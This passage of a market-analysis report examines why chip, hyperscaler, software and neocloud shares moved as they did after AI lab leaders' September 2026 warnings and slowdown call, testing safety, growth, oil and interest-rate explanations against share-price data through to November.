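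Later events count against the idea that the warnings were cover for slow growth. Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion in about five weeks, so the slowdown was not the "uncontrollable" one Burry had described. In November Amodei, who could see that recovery, proposed legislation to pace the frontier labs. If he had spoken in September only to excuse weak sales, he would have had much less reason to continue once sales improved.

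Anthropic also made little use of safety as an excuse for slow growth. According to Rijo and Nolan, the company attributed its quarterly loss mainly to expensive computing and the donation charge, and said price cuts had held back revenue. Neither account of the filing mentions a decision to grow more slowly for the sake of safety.

Amodei also had less to fear from disappointed shareholders than most chief executives. According to the prospectus's cover, a company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders. New investors could not vote him out after a poor quarter, though he still needed them to pay a good price for the shares.

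The claim that safety fears were a cover for slowing growth does not hold for OpenAI. Its growth was speeding up when Altman endorsed Amodei's call, and the company had been telling investors so since August. The revenue figures therefore fit the claim better for Amodei than for Altman, although OpenAI was the company that had put off its IPO.

OpenAI's behaviour in the autumn gives other grounds for suspicion. In *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, Landymore (2026) wrote that the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, or $40 billion a year, so the $70 billion figure can hardly have measured the same thing. If OpenAI was giving investors such a flattering figure in September, it was hiding the size of its business, not preparing excuses for it. But a company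 that had to correct such a figure would have good reason to keep its accounts private for another year, so Burry may have been right to doubt that safety was the main reason for the delay.

However, OpenAI's pause in training looks like slightly better evidence of real concern once its timing is considered, because CBINEWS had reported a pause in work on some new models in August, before the public pressure of September.

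### What investors could have concluded

Anyone who sold chip shares on 14 September because the essay made them suspect weak sales would have been guessing. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was slightly above what the August run rate implied, and OpenAI's was about what its own run rate implied.

The known slowdown at Anthropic also cannot explain why shares fell on Monday 14 September, because investors had been able to work it out since August. For revenue fears to have caused the fall that day, investors would have had to infer from the essay that growth had weakened further since then. That was a reasonable worry, because Amodei could see daily sales and they could not. Growth had in fact weakened further, though not enough to make the quarter a bad one. The weak-revenue claim is therefore possible but lacks direct support, because the essay contained no bad news about sales.

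The release of the real figures might have shown how much investors cared about the slowdown. But Anthropic published them the day before the midterm elections, and the fall in AI shares after the vote obscured any reaction.

The price of Anthropic's shares is more informative, because buyers could see the slower third quarter and the October recovery. The company first asked for $70 to $78 a share, which valued it at up to $1.4 trillion, well below the $2 trillion that some news outlets had reported. It later set the price at $83, above that range, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*.

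At that price, Anthropic was worth about 18 times its run rate. AllMind calculated a multiple of 20.5 at the $965 billion valuation from Anthropic's last private funding round. The two valuations may not count shares in the same way, and AI shares in general had fallen by November. Even if slower growth explained the whole difference, investors who knew about the slowdown valued Anthropic only about a tenth lower per dollar of sales.

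## Which shares fell, which rose, and what that reveals

The differences in how companies' shares moved on 14 September are a better guide to why investors sold than revenue figures, which show only what investors could have known. This is because extinction, slower AI development and weak AI revenue would not all hurt the same shares.

Any of these fears could lower the shares of companies that sell chips and power equipment. Slower AI development might help the hyperscalers that buy from them, while weak AI revenue would hurt those that depend on the labs, so hyperscaler shares are better evidence of which fear caused the fall. Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon all rent computing power to the labs and own stakes in them.

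The table compares these predictions with the results. The results for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and neoclouds come from Roytburg and describe trading at 11:26 am in New York. The rest cover the whole day and come from 金融界 (chips), 樊 (Siemens Energy), Choe (software) and Xinhua (health care).

| Companies | If investors feared extinction | If they feared slower development | If they feared weak AI revenue | What happened |
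|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Fall | Fall a lot | Fall a lot | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index −5.86% |
| Power equipment | Fall | Fall a lot | Fall a lot | Siemens Energy more than −8% |
| Neoclouds | Fall | Fall a lot | Fall a lot | Under pressure |
| Alphabet and Microsoft | Fall | Little change or rise | Fall | Almost +2% and +1.6% |
| Amazon | Fall | Little change or rise | Fall | About −1.6% |
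| Meta | Fall | Little change or rise | Little change or fall | About +1.4% |
| Software companies that AI threatens | Fall | Rise | Depends on why revenue is weak | Autodesk +7.8%, Adobe +5.3% |
| Health care | Fall | Little change | Little change | +1.35% |

The split between chipmakers and their customers was already visible an hour earlier, at 10:24 am, when Tiarsmith (2026) described it in *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*. Alphabet and Meta probably gained more in the afternoon, because they dominate the communication services sector, which closed 2.79% higher. The sector would be unlikely to rise that much with both of them up less than 2%. The sector figures reveal little about Microsoft because it belongs to the same sector as Nvidia.

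### Fear of extinction and fear of hackers

The share moves fit poorly with the claim that investors were afraid of an AI catastrophe. Although eight of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell, an investor who expected AI to kill everyone would have had no reason to prefer drug companies to chipmakers.

Investors do seem to have taken the danger of cyberattacks seriously. 정 reported that the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike rose 13.9% to a record high, while Palo Alto Networks gained 13.1%, Okta 12% and SailPoint 15.3%. The investment bank Evercore ISI expected demand for security and monitoring to continue even if AI development slowed. Continued demand is a reason for these shares to hold steady, but hardly for them to rise 12% or more in a day. Amodei's warning about a botnet is a better explanation, since companies that fear such attacks will spend more on defence.

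So safety fears may partly explain the fall, but the danger was hacking, which companies can pay to prevent. The buyers evidently expected customers to survive and pay for that protection.

### Chips, machines and memory

Shares in companies that make equipment for manufacturing and testing chips generally fell further than Nvidia's. Teradyne, which makes machines that test chips, lost 13.3%, according to 金融界. Lam Research lost more than 8%, and Applied Materials and ASML each lost more than 7%, while Nvidia lost 3.4%.

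Fear of slower growth would produce this order. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 machines, replaces ten a year and needs another 20 to expand by 20%, so it buys 30. If it expands by only 10%, it buys 20. The chipmaker is still growing, but its equipment supplier gets a third fewer orders.

Memory and storage makers show a similar pattern. The closer a company's products were to an AI processor, the more its shares generally fell. SK Hynix is the main supplier of high-bandwidth memory for Nvidia's AI processors, so Moadel considered it the most direct gauge of demand for training. Its American shares fell 7.6%. Micron fell 5.25%, the flash memory maker SanDisk fell 4.98%, and the hard drive makers Western Digital and Seagate fell 4.53% and 2.97%. Kioxia was an exception, since it makes flash memory but fell 6.4% in Tokyo.

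In an early report, Moadel wrote that memory shares were leading the fall. But by the close, Micron and SanDisk had both lost less than the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, so worry about a memory glut can't have been the main reason chip shares fell.

Some of the selling was probably indiscriminate. Skyworks, best known for radio chips in mobile phones, lost 10.29%, though nothing in Amodei's essay suggested that people would buy fewer phones. Either Skyworks had problems of its own or investors were selling chip shares in general.

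Timothy Arcuri, a UBS analyst, didn't expect a large slowdown, because the leading labs had only recently started big new infrastructure projects. But he said, according to APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026), that chip companies could meet expectations only if data centre construction went extremely well. That would explain why shares fell so much over a doubtful threat. It doesn't show which threat investors feared, because the labs would order fewer chips whether they chose to slow down or ran short of money.

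### How a slowdown could help the biggest buyers

Gil Luria argues that the hyperscalers could gain from a slowdown, but that depends on their existing customers continuing to pay after construction stops. A hypothetical company illustrates how stopping construction affects its cash in a single year.

| | Keeps building | Stops adding capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers, after running costs | 100 | 100 |
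| Spent on replacing old equipment | 30 | 30 |
| Spent on extra data centres | 60 | 0 |
| Cash left for shareholders | 10 | 70 |

More cash this year does not necessarily make the company more valuable, because the extra data centres would have earned money later. Suppose they cost 60 and would bring in 5 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 10%, that income is worth 50 today, so shareholders are 10 better off without the data centres. If they would bring in 8 a year, the income is worth 80, and shareholders are 20 worse off without them.

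Luria's argument therefore explains a rise in Alphabet's shares only if investors already suspected that its newest data centres weren't worth the money. Some investors had such doubts by June, when Reuters' *U.S. tech megacaps slide as SpaceX extends slump, AI expense concerns grow* (2026) attributed a fall in Alphabet and Amazon shares to worries about AI spending.

A company might build data centres of doubtful value because it fears losing customers to a rival that builds more. If so, it can't safely stop alone, but it would gain if everyone stopped together. A joint call from several leaders was better news for the hyperscalers than one company's decision to cut back would have been.

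Luria's comparison with Amazon's warehouses is a little too optimistic. Amazon had spare room to grow into, whereas AI chips were scarce in September 2026, so a hyperscaler that stopped building would soon have had to turn away new business. Chips also need replacing much sooner than warehouses do. Stopping would free up cash, but the revenue growth Luria also expected might not last long.

Dan Ives's point about rivals catching up could also explain some of the gains, including those of software companies. On this view, Meta gains without saving any money, because it keeps building while the leaders wait. But Meta would then still be buying chips, which makes the fall in chip shares harder to explain. Luria's argument explains both the gains and the losses, though each man could be right about different companies.

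Meta's rise is also weaker evidence than Alphabet's because Meta had good news of its own. It had just launched Muse, an AI agent with paid subscriptions, and its shares rose 6% on 9 September (Moadel, 2026, *Meta Rises 6% as Muse AI Agent Arrives With Paid Subscription Tiers*). Some of Monday's buyers may still have been responding to the launch.

### Amazon and the owners of the labs

Luria's explanation does not easily account for Amazon, whose shares fell about 1.6% that morning. Amazon stood to save as much as its rivals by building less. The weak-revenue claim would explain the fall, since Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it.

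But the same is true of Alphabet, so investors who sold Amazon because they doubted Anthropic's sales should have sold Alphabet as well, unless they expected Google's own models to win the customers Anthropic lost. Oil is a simpler explanation, because higher oil prices make parcels more expensive to deliver and leave shoppers with less to spend. Neither effect would do much harm to Alphabet, Microsoft or Meta.

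SpaceX, which develops the Grok models as well as launching rockets, was the closest thing to a frontier lab with listed shares. Choe reported that it fell 2% after Elon Musk backed the slowdown. On 22 October, when investors were worried about how companies would pay for their AI projects, it fell 9.14%, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：芯片、存储、光概念大幅回落 纳指重挫2.6％* (2026). If the September warnings had made investors doubt the labs' finances, SpaceX would probably have fallen by more than 2%. This is only weak evidence, though, because most of what SpaceX does isn't AI.

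### SoftBank and the neoclouds

SoftBank's shares had already fallen sharply before September, dropping as much as 13% on 26 June on reports that OpenAI might delay its IPO (IANS, *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay*, 2026). SoftBank expected to have invested about $65 billion in OpenAI by October. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, said in 金融界's *受OpenAI IPO可能推迟影响 软银股价暴跌* (2026) that the timing mattered because an IPO would give that stake a market price. Investors could then value SoftBank's whole portfolio more easily, and might stop marking its shares down for the uncertainty.

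In June, the lab leaders had not yet called for a slowdown, so a delayed IPO can evidently cause a fall of that size by itself. Euronews' *SoftBank shares plunge as calls grow to slow AI development* (2026) tied September's fall to the calls for a slowdown. That may be partly right, since the delay was no longer much of a surprise by then. But Altman's announcement confirmed what had been a rumour, and nobody can tell how much of the fall that confirmation caused.

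SoftBank had also borrowed heavily to buy its stake. The day after the fall, *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company had secured a loan larger than the $10 billion it had sought.

Debt makes share prices more sensitive to any bad news. If a company has data centres worth 100 and debts of 80, shareholders are left with 20. If the data centres then lose 5% of their value, the debts stay the same and the shareholders' part drops to 15, a loss of 25%.

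CoreWeave and Nebius are in much the same position. Insider Monkey called them "exceptionally direct tests of the AI spending debate", but their share prices can only show whether investors expect less AI spending, not why. Neoclouds would sign fewer new contracts if the labs slowed down, and might not get paid for existing ones if the labs ran short of money. That Monday's high bond yields were also bad for any company that relies on borrowing.

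The neoclouds' shares had also been sliding before the essay. Nebius rebounded on Wednesday 16 September but was still down 21% in a month (Moadel, 2026, *Nebius Is Still Down 21% in a Month*). Debt remained a problem in October. CoreWeave, Nebius and Oracle fell between 5% and 7% on a day when cloud software companies barely moved (Moadel, 2026, *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off*).

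The later losses at CoreWeave and Nebius support one part of Luria's argument. He had said that CoreWeave and Nvidia would suffer if the hyperscalers stopped building. On 30 October, CoreWeave fell 11% and Nebius 9% after Microsoft and Alphabet surprised investors with their spending plans (Moadel (2026), in *CoreWeave Sinks 11%, Nebius Tumbles 9%*). Investors plainly thought the neoclouds depended on the hyperscalers' budgets.

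### Similar splits on other days

Hyperscalers would also have more spare cash if weak demand for AI led them to stop building. Luria's example is closer to that case, since Amazon cut back on warehouses after the pandemic boom in online shopping had faded. An investor who feared weak growth could therefore still have bought Alphabet if she expected it to cut spending faster than it lost customers.

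Something similar may have happened on 23 June, when a fund of chip shares fell 7% but Microsoft and Amazon rose. Investors were questioning whether debt-funded AI spending made sense, according to 财联社's *美股收盘：AI投资热潮遭重新审视，芯片股重挫拖累纳指跌超2%* (2026).

On 24 August, investors worried about political opposition to data centres. 财联社's *美股收盘：科技股承压纳指跌0.76%，多重重磅变量将接踵而至* (2026) reported that Texas governor Greg Abbott had paused approvals for connecting new data centres to the state's power grid. Chip shares fell again, while Meta and Amazon rose.

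The table compares those days with 14 September and two others. The chip figures are for a fund of chip shares, except the one for 14 September, which is for the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index.

| Day in 2026 | What reports said investors feared | Chips | Alphabet | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 June | Wasteful AI spending, paid for with debt | −7.0% | −1% | +1.8% | +0.6% | −0.3% | 财联社 |
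| 17 July | Slower growth in AI spending; overpriced chip shares | −2.2% | −2.2% | −1.8% | −1.1% | −2.8% | 财联社 |
| 24 August | Political limits on data centres | −2.4% | – | – | +1.3% | +1.7% | 财联社 |
| 14 September (11:26 am) | A slowdown by the labs | almost −6% | almost +2% | +1.6% | −1.6% | +1.4% | Roytburg |
| 22 October | Too much AI spending and too little money to fund it | −6.0% | −3.1% | −2.2% | −4.6% | −7.0% | 财联社 |

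August most resembles September, because in both cases investors had reason to think that something other than weak demand would limit the building of data centres. October was the reverse. Meta had just disclosed about $825 billion of spending commitments, and its shares fell more than any other hyperscaler's. Investors seem to have liked the prospect of hyperscalers spending less and disliked Meta's promise to spend so much. July fits this pattern less well. All four hyperscalers fell even though some investors were betting on slower growth in AI spending, but by the end of that day people were selling most kinds of shares.

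In June, doubts about whether AI spending would pay off produced a split much like September's without any warning, which is the main problem for the safety explanation. The pattern on 14 September is therefore strong evidence against fear of extinction as the cause, but only moderate evidence against fear about growth.

The rise in software shares somewhat strengthens the case against growth fears as the explanation. Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe had all fallen earlier because investors thought AI products would undercut them, but on 14 September they rose between 5.3% and 7.8%. A fund of software shares reportedly beat a fund of chip shares by 10.7 percentage points that day, the widest single-day gap on record. If the chip fund fell about as much as the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the software fund gained nearly 5%.

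On 5 June, by contrast, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 10% after Broadcom reported disappointing demand for its custom AI chips, according to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Software shares can't have gained more than about 0.7% that day, since September's gap was the record. Strong jobs figures had also raised fears of higher interest rates in June, but investors had the same fear in September and software shares still jumped.

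Part of the jump may have come from funds that owned chip shares and had bet against software shares. They would have closed both positions together, and closing the software bet meant buying software shares. Still, slower AI development is an obvious reason to buy Adobe shares, because it gives the company more time to respond. Weak AI revenue is a good reason only if customers have lost interest in AI. The signs of weakness that summer were price cuts and cheap Chinese models, and cheaper AI would make Adobe's problem worse.

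## Oil, interest rates and the weeks that followed

Bond yields had been climbing for a week before Amodei published his essay, and oil was already above $100 a barrel. Investors therefore had reasons to sell on 14 September unrelated to AI safety or the labs' revenue. They also expected the Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, to raise interest rates that Wednesday.

The day ended better than Roytburg's morning figures suggest. He reported Brent crude at $108 and the ten-year government bond yield at 5%, but Brent settled at $105.68, only 1% above Friday's price, and the yield eased to 4.987%, according to 정. The VIX, which measures how much options traders expect the S&P 500 to swing, rose nearly 8% to 17.10, still a fairly calm level.

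### Why higher yields hurt distant profits

Someone who can earn 5% a year by lending to the American government will pay less for a company's uncertain future profits. Higher yields therefore raise the rate at which investors discount those profits, and the value of the most distant profits falls most. If the discount rate rises from 10% to 10.1%, a payment due in two years loses about 0.2% of its value today, while one due in twenty years loses 1.8%, because the higher rate compounds over twenty years.

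Rising yields had too similar an effect on different companies to explain why chip shares fell so much more than the rest of the market. They could well have hurt chipmakers more than most, because chipmakers' shares were priced for years of fast growth, but the difference would have been small. The hypothetical chip supplier from earlier in this report lost 6% of its value when the discount rate rose by 0.4 percentage points. The same rise would take 5.4% off the value of a company whose cash flow grows 3% a year, and 3.8% off one whose cash flow never grows. A rise in yields big enough to cause the fall in chip shares would have lowered nearly all other shares too, yet the S&P 500 fell by half a percent, and Alphabet and Microsoft rose.

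Markets had also mostly priced in the Fed's decision by Friday, when traders put the chance of a rate rise at about 90%. Estimates on Monday ranged from 88% to 95%. With a quarter-point rise, a move from 90% to 95% increases the interest rate investors expect by little more than a hundredth of a percentage point. But traders did come to expect more rises later in the year, and TheStreet Pro reported that by Monday's close they had fully priced in a second one by December.

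Interest rates could have affected the shares of chipmakers and their customers differently in another way. Higher rates make it more expensive to borrow for new data centres, which means fewer orders for chips. They hurt companies that build with borrowed money more than Alphabet and Microsoft, which might even gain if indebted rivals had to stop building. This is a better argument than the one about distant profits, and it fits the falls in neocloud shares that day. But it doesn't explain why investors would have reached this conclusion on that Monday, when yields had already been rising for a week. It also implies that chip shares should have stayed weak while yields were high.

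### The Fed's week

The next three days help test whether oil and interest rates explain the fall in AI shares. In the table, Monday's share prices and oil price come from Xinhua, and Tuesday's figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Fed begins policy meeting* (2026). Wednesday's share prices come from Associated Press' *U.S. stocks slip after the Fed hikes interest rates* (2026). Thursday's figures come from 楚楚's *纳指涨超430点！资金回流半导体板块，芯片股大幅反弹，金银收涨* (2026). Subtracting Thursday's changes from Thursday's figures gives Wednesday's oil price and yield.

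| September 2026 | Brent crude | Ten-year yield | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Dow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14 | $105.68 | 4.99% | −0.48% | −0.56% | −0.29% |
| Tuesday 15 | $108.75 | 5.04% | −0.45% | −0.78% | −0.63% |
| Wednesday 16 | $105.83 | 5.01% | −0.4% | under −0.1% | −1.2% |
| Thursday 17 | $104.82 | 4.94% | +1.14% | +1.69% | +0.61% |

Oil rose nearly three times as much on Tuesday as on Monday, and the ten-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. If oil and yields had caused Monday's fall in technology shares, those shares should have fallen more on Tuesday. Technology was the worst sector on Monday, down 1.67%, but on Tuesday the worst were consumer discretionary (companies selling things people can do without), down 1.76%, and utilities, down 1.2%. One would expect expensive oil and high yields to hurt those two sectors; utilities, for instance, borrow heavily.

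On Wednesday the Fed raised its main rate for the first time in three years, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. The rise surprised hardly anyone, but the forecasts and comments that came with it were harsher than expected. The median Fed official now forecast a rate of 4.1% at the end of the year, up from 3.8% three months before, and the chairman, Kevin Warsh, said repeatedly that inflation was too high. The S&P 500 was down 1% at one point (Roytburg, 2026, *Stocks slide toward lowest level since July after Warsh's hawkish press conference*). By the close the Dow, which has older and steadier companies, had lost 1.2%, while the technology-heavy Nasdaq was practically unchanged. Under the argument about distant profits, the Nasdaq should have fallen more than the Dow.

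Thursday fits that argument better. Yields fell by 0.07 percentage points, oil prices fell for a second day and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index gained 3.14%. 楚楚 described chip shares as sensitive to interest rates and said lower yields had relieved the pressure on expensive growth companies. But a fall of 0.07 percentage points in the discount rate adds only about 1% to the value of the hypothetical chip supplier, so most of the gain probably had other causes.

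Thursday's rally does show how shares tend to move when relief about oil and interest rates reaches the whole market. Nine of the S&P 500's eleven sectors rose, according to TheStreet Pro's *Tech-Led Rally Lifts S&P 500 To Best Day Since Early August*, and chipmakers and hyperscalers rose together.

| Company | Monday 14 September | Thursday 17 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −3.36% | +2.54% |
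| AMD | −4.4% | +6.36% |
| Micron | −5.25% | +5.50% |
| Alphabet | almost +2% (11:26 am) | +1.27% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% (11:26 am) | +1.52% |
| Meta | +1.4% (11:26 am) | +1.34% |
| Amazon | −1.6% (11:26 am) | +2.13% |

Monday did not simply reverse Thursday's moves, because Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta did not fall along with Nvidia. Only Amazon did, which supports the earlier suggestion that its fall had more to do with oil than with AI.

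### Back above Friday's price in four sessions

Chip shares recovered within a week. 金融界 reported that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost 692.72 points on 14 September, which puts its close the Friday before at about 11,820. During trading on Monday 21 September it was up 3% at 12,279.52, according to 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至3%，报12279.52点* (2026), so it must have closed at about 11,920 on Friday 18 September. Even allowing for rounding, that is above its level before the essay.

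The later closes in the table come from similar calculations, using a reading of 12,715.93 from 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至2% ARM股价上涨6%* (2026) and one of 12,755.47 on 1 October from 东方财富网's *费城半导体指数涨1%* (2026).

| Close | Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (approximate) | Compared with 11 September |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September | 11,820 | – |
| 14 September | 11,130 | −5.9% |
| 18 September | 11,920 | +1% |
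| 28 September | 12,470 | +5% |
| 30 September | 12,630 | +7% |

By the end of the month the index had regained more than twice what it lost on the 14th. A rising market cannot explain this, because the S&P 500 lost 0.45% over September and the Dow lost 4.29% (东方财富网, *全球市场：美股三大指数收盘涨跌不一 道指跌近1% 微软第三季度累涨超37%*, 2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Every S&P Sector Fell in September Except One*, attributed the losses in ten of the eleven sectors to oil prices and yields rising together.

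The recovery is also the best evidence against interest rates as the main cause of Monday's fall. On 28 September the ten-year yield reached 5.27%, well above its level on the 14th, yet chip shares were about 12% higher. If a 5% yield had caused chip shares to fall 6%, a 5.27% yield should have pushed them lower still. Good news about chips may have outweighed the higher yield by then, but if so, yields can't have mattered very much.

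September's fall looks less unusual beside the weeks before it. *费城半导体指数跌6%，报11114.65点* (每日经济新闻, 2026) lists alerts showing that the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was also down 6% at one point on 18 August, from a close of about 12,620 the day before. At the end of September, chip shares were roughly where they had been in mid-August, so an investor who checked her portfolio once a month might not have noticed the fall.

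Borrowed money may have made these swings larger. Margin debt, the money investors borrow from their brokers, had reached a record $1.502 trillion in June after growing 77% in fourteen months, according to 金融界's *三家AI实验室呼吁放缓模型迭代，费城半导体指数跌幅扩大至6%，美股保证金债务遭三重利空围攻* (2026). Debt magnifies investors' losses, and when their shares fall, their brokers may demand more cash or sell the shares. These sales can push prices below what investors think the shares are worth, and prices then recover when the sales stop. But some bad news has to start the selling, and margin debt magnifies the fall in the same way whatever the news is.

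### What a quick recovery can show

Prices alone can't show that investors reconsidered the warnings and decided they were false, because chip shares depend on whether anyone slows down, not on whether the danger is real.

Suppose an investor thinks there is an 80% chance that the warnings are true, and a 20% chance that the labs will slow down if they are. She also assumes that the labs won't slow down if the warnings are false. That makes a slowdown 16% likely. An increase of 16 percentage points could account for Monday's fall if a slowdown would wipe out the index's gains for the year. A few days later she might cut the chance that the labs would act on true warnings to 5%, or cut the chance that the warnings are true to 20%. Either way a slowdown is now 4% likely and she will pay the same price for Nvidia, though in the first case she is as worried about AI as she was before.

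That week's news gave investors reason to doubt that demand for chips was slowing, but it had no bearing on whether a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet. On Tuesday Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, wrote that he saw "no signs of slowing in customer orders", long-term agreements or chip prices. He raised his forecast for the chip market in 2030 from $2.7 trillion to $3.2 trillion. On Thursday Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company could supply only half of what its customers wanted, and Intel's shares rose 7.67% (金融界's *美股收涨，半导体板块暴力反弹，英特尔市值一夜飙升超2700亿元，黄仁勋预计明年芯片销量翻倍* (2026)). Jensen Huang expected chip sales to double the following year.

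It also doesn't prove that no slowdown was coming. Customers had placed those orders before Amodei wrote, and a lab that planned to slow down would have been unlikely to cancel its contracts within three days.

The recovery is weak evidence against the growth explanation. If investors had sold because they suspected weak sales at the labs, the obvious reassurance would have been the labs' sales figures, and Anthropic did not publish its third-quarter figures until November. But Arya's and Tan's remarks would have reassured them too, since full order books suggest that customers want AI. News of strong chip demand would ease fears of weak revenue as much as fears of slower development.

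Relief about the Fed may also have contributed. Before the rate rise, the Chinese investment bank CICC had argued that a small, precautionary increase might end the pressure on shares, because investors would have the bad news behind them. Thursday's rally fits that forecast, which deserves more weight than a reporter's same-day account because CICC made it in advance. Ross Mayfield, a strategist at Baird, also thought investors took some comfort from the Fed's unanimous vote.

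The recovery counts most against the view that on 14 September investors accepted a lasting change in AI's prospects, whether because of danger, an agreed speed limit or failing sales. If they had, chip shares should have stayed down. Instead, they gained 7% between 11 and 30 September while most of the market fell. They might have risen even further without the essay, but the gain makes a large permanent loss unlikely.

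### The larger fall in October

In October chip shares fell much further, and this time reporters blamed financial concerns. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell for eight trading days in a row up to Friday 16 October, its longest losing streak since October 2008, and lost about 15.7%, according to The Straits Times' *Nasdaq climbs as US chip and AI-linked stocks bounce back* (2026). The total loss was more than two and a half times the drop on 14 September, but it was spread over eight days, at an average of about 2% a day.

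The losing streak probably erased September's recovery. To stay above its 11 September level, the index would have had to start the streak at about 14,020. That is 10% higher than it stood on 1 October, only three trading days earlier.

Investors feared that higher interest rates would cut investment in AI data centres, and worried more generally about who would pay for them. The selling centred on CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that lost more than a quarter of its value in a week because of its $50 billion of debt. Each extra percentage point of interest would cost it $500 million a year once it had refinanced that debt.

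In this case, higher interest rates hurt chipmakers by reducing orders. Suppose a data centre earns 8% a year on what it cost to build. A neocloud will build it if it can borrow at 6%, but not if it has to pay 9%. At 9%, Nvidia loses a sale even though nobody has called for a slowdown and customers want as much AI as ever.

October's fall therefore reflects a third kind of bad news for chipmakers, which neither explanation of September's fall fully covers. It is closer to the growth explanation, because a company whose AI business earned enough to pay for its data centres wouldn't have to borrow. It also fits Michael Burry's general view that the boom is a bubble, but it barely supports his claim that the leaders' warnings were cover for slowing growth, because investors feared the debts of the companies building data centres rather than the labs' sales.

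Chip shares rose strongly in the second half of September while yields went up, so whatever worried investors about debt in October wasn't yet enough to keep them away. This counts against seeing September's fall as the start of October's, although neoclouds and other indebted companies fell both times, and investors sometimes ignore a risk for weeks until one company's troubles draw attention to it.

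The streak ended on Monday 19 October, when the index gained 1.6%. Michael James, a trader at Rosenblatt Securities, said that nothing had changed since Friday except that "nothing bad happened over the weekend", and that prices had fallen so far that a rebound was due. If he was right, chip shares rose without any new cause, so the size of a rise or fall on a Monday may not match the importance of what happened on the Saturday.

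### November and the later warnings

Chip shares fell in September even though chip sales were still growing very fast. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, reported on 3 November that worldwide chip sales reached $172.58 billion in September, 7.9% more than in August and nearly two and a half times as much as a year earlier. Most of those chips must have been ordered before the essay came out, so we can't tell from these figures what the labs decided afterwards.

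Two days later the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 12.25%, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026), which warned against linking the fall to the sales figures. The 12.25% figure comes from a single outlet, so it needs some caution. If it is right, the fall was about twice that of 14 September.

Anthropic's third-quarter accounts are an unlikely cause, because the company filed them on 2 November and investors had two full trading days to react before the 5th. The midterm elections on 3 November are a more likely cause. Burton blamed that month's fall in AI shares on fear that the Democrats' victory would lead to an AI slowdown, although the timing doesn't quite fit here either, since the first trading day after the vote was the 4th. If Burton was right, investors feared a slowdown imposed by politicians more than one proposed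 by the labs. That would make sense, since Gil Luria's objection to the September call was that nobody had to obey it.

Two more warnings followed in November. Amodei published the second part of his essay, and on 24 November Axios reported that employees of the leading labs were afraid of models their companies had not released. These warnings don't exactly repeat September's experiment, because prices respond to what investors didn't already expect, and by then Amodei's views on the pace of AI were well known. If investors had already allowed for the first part of his essay, the slowdown claim would predict a small reaction to the second.

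The Axios report could be the more useful test of the catastrophe claim, because it was mainly about danger inside the labs rather than a plan to slow AI development. But a fall in chip shares on 24 November would support that claim only if bank and drug company shares had fallen too. Without share prices for those days, the November warnings can't count as evidence for either explanation.
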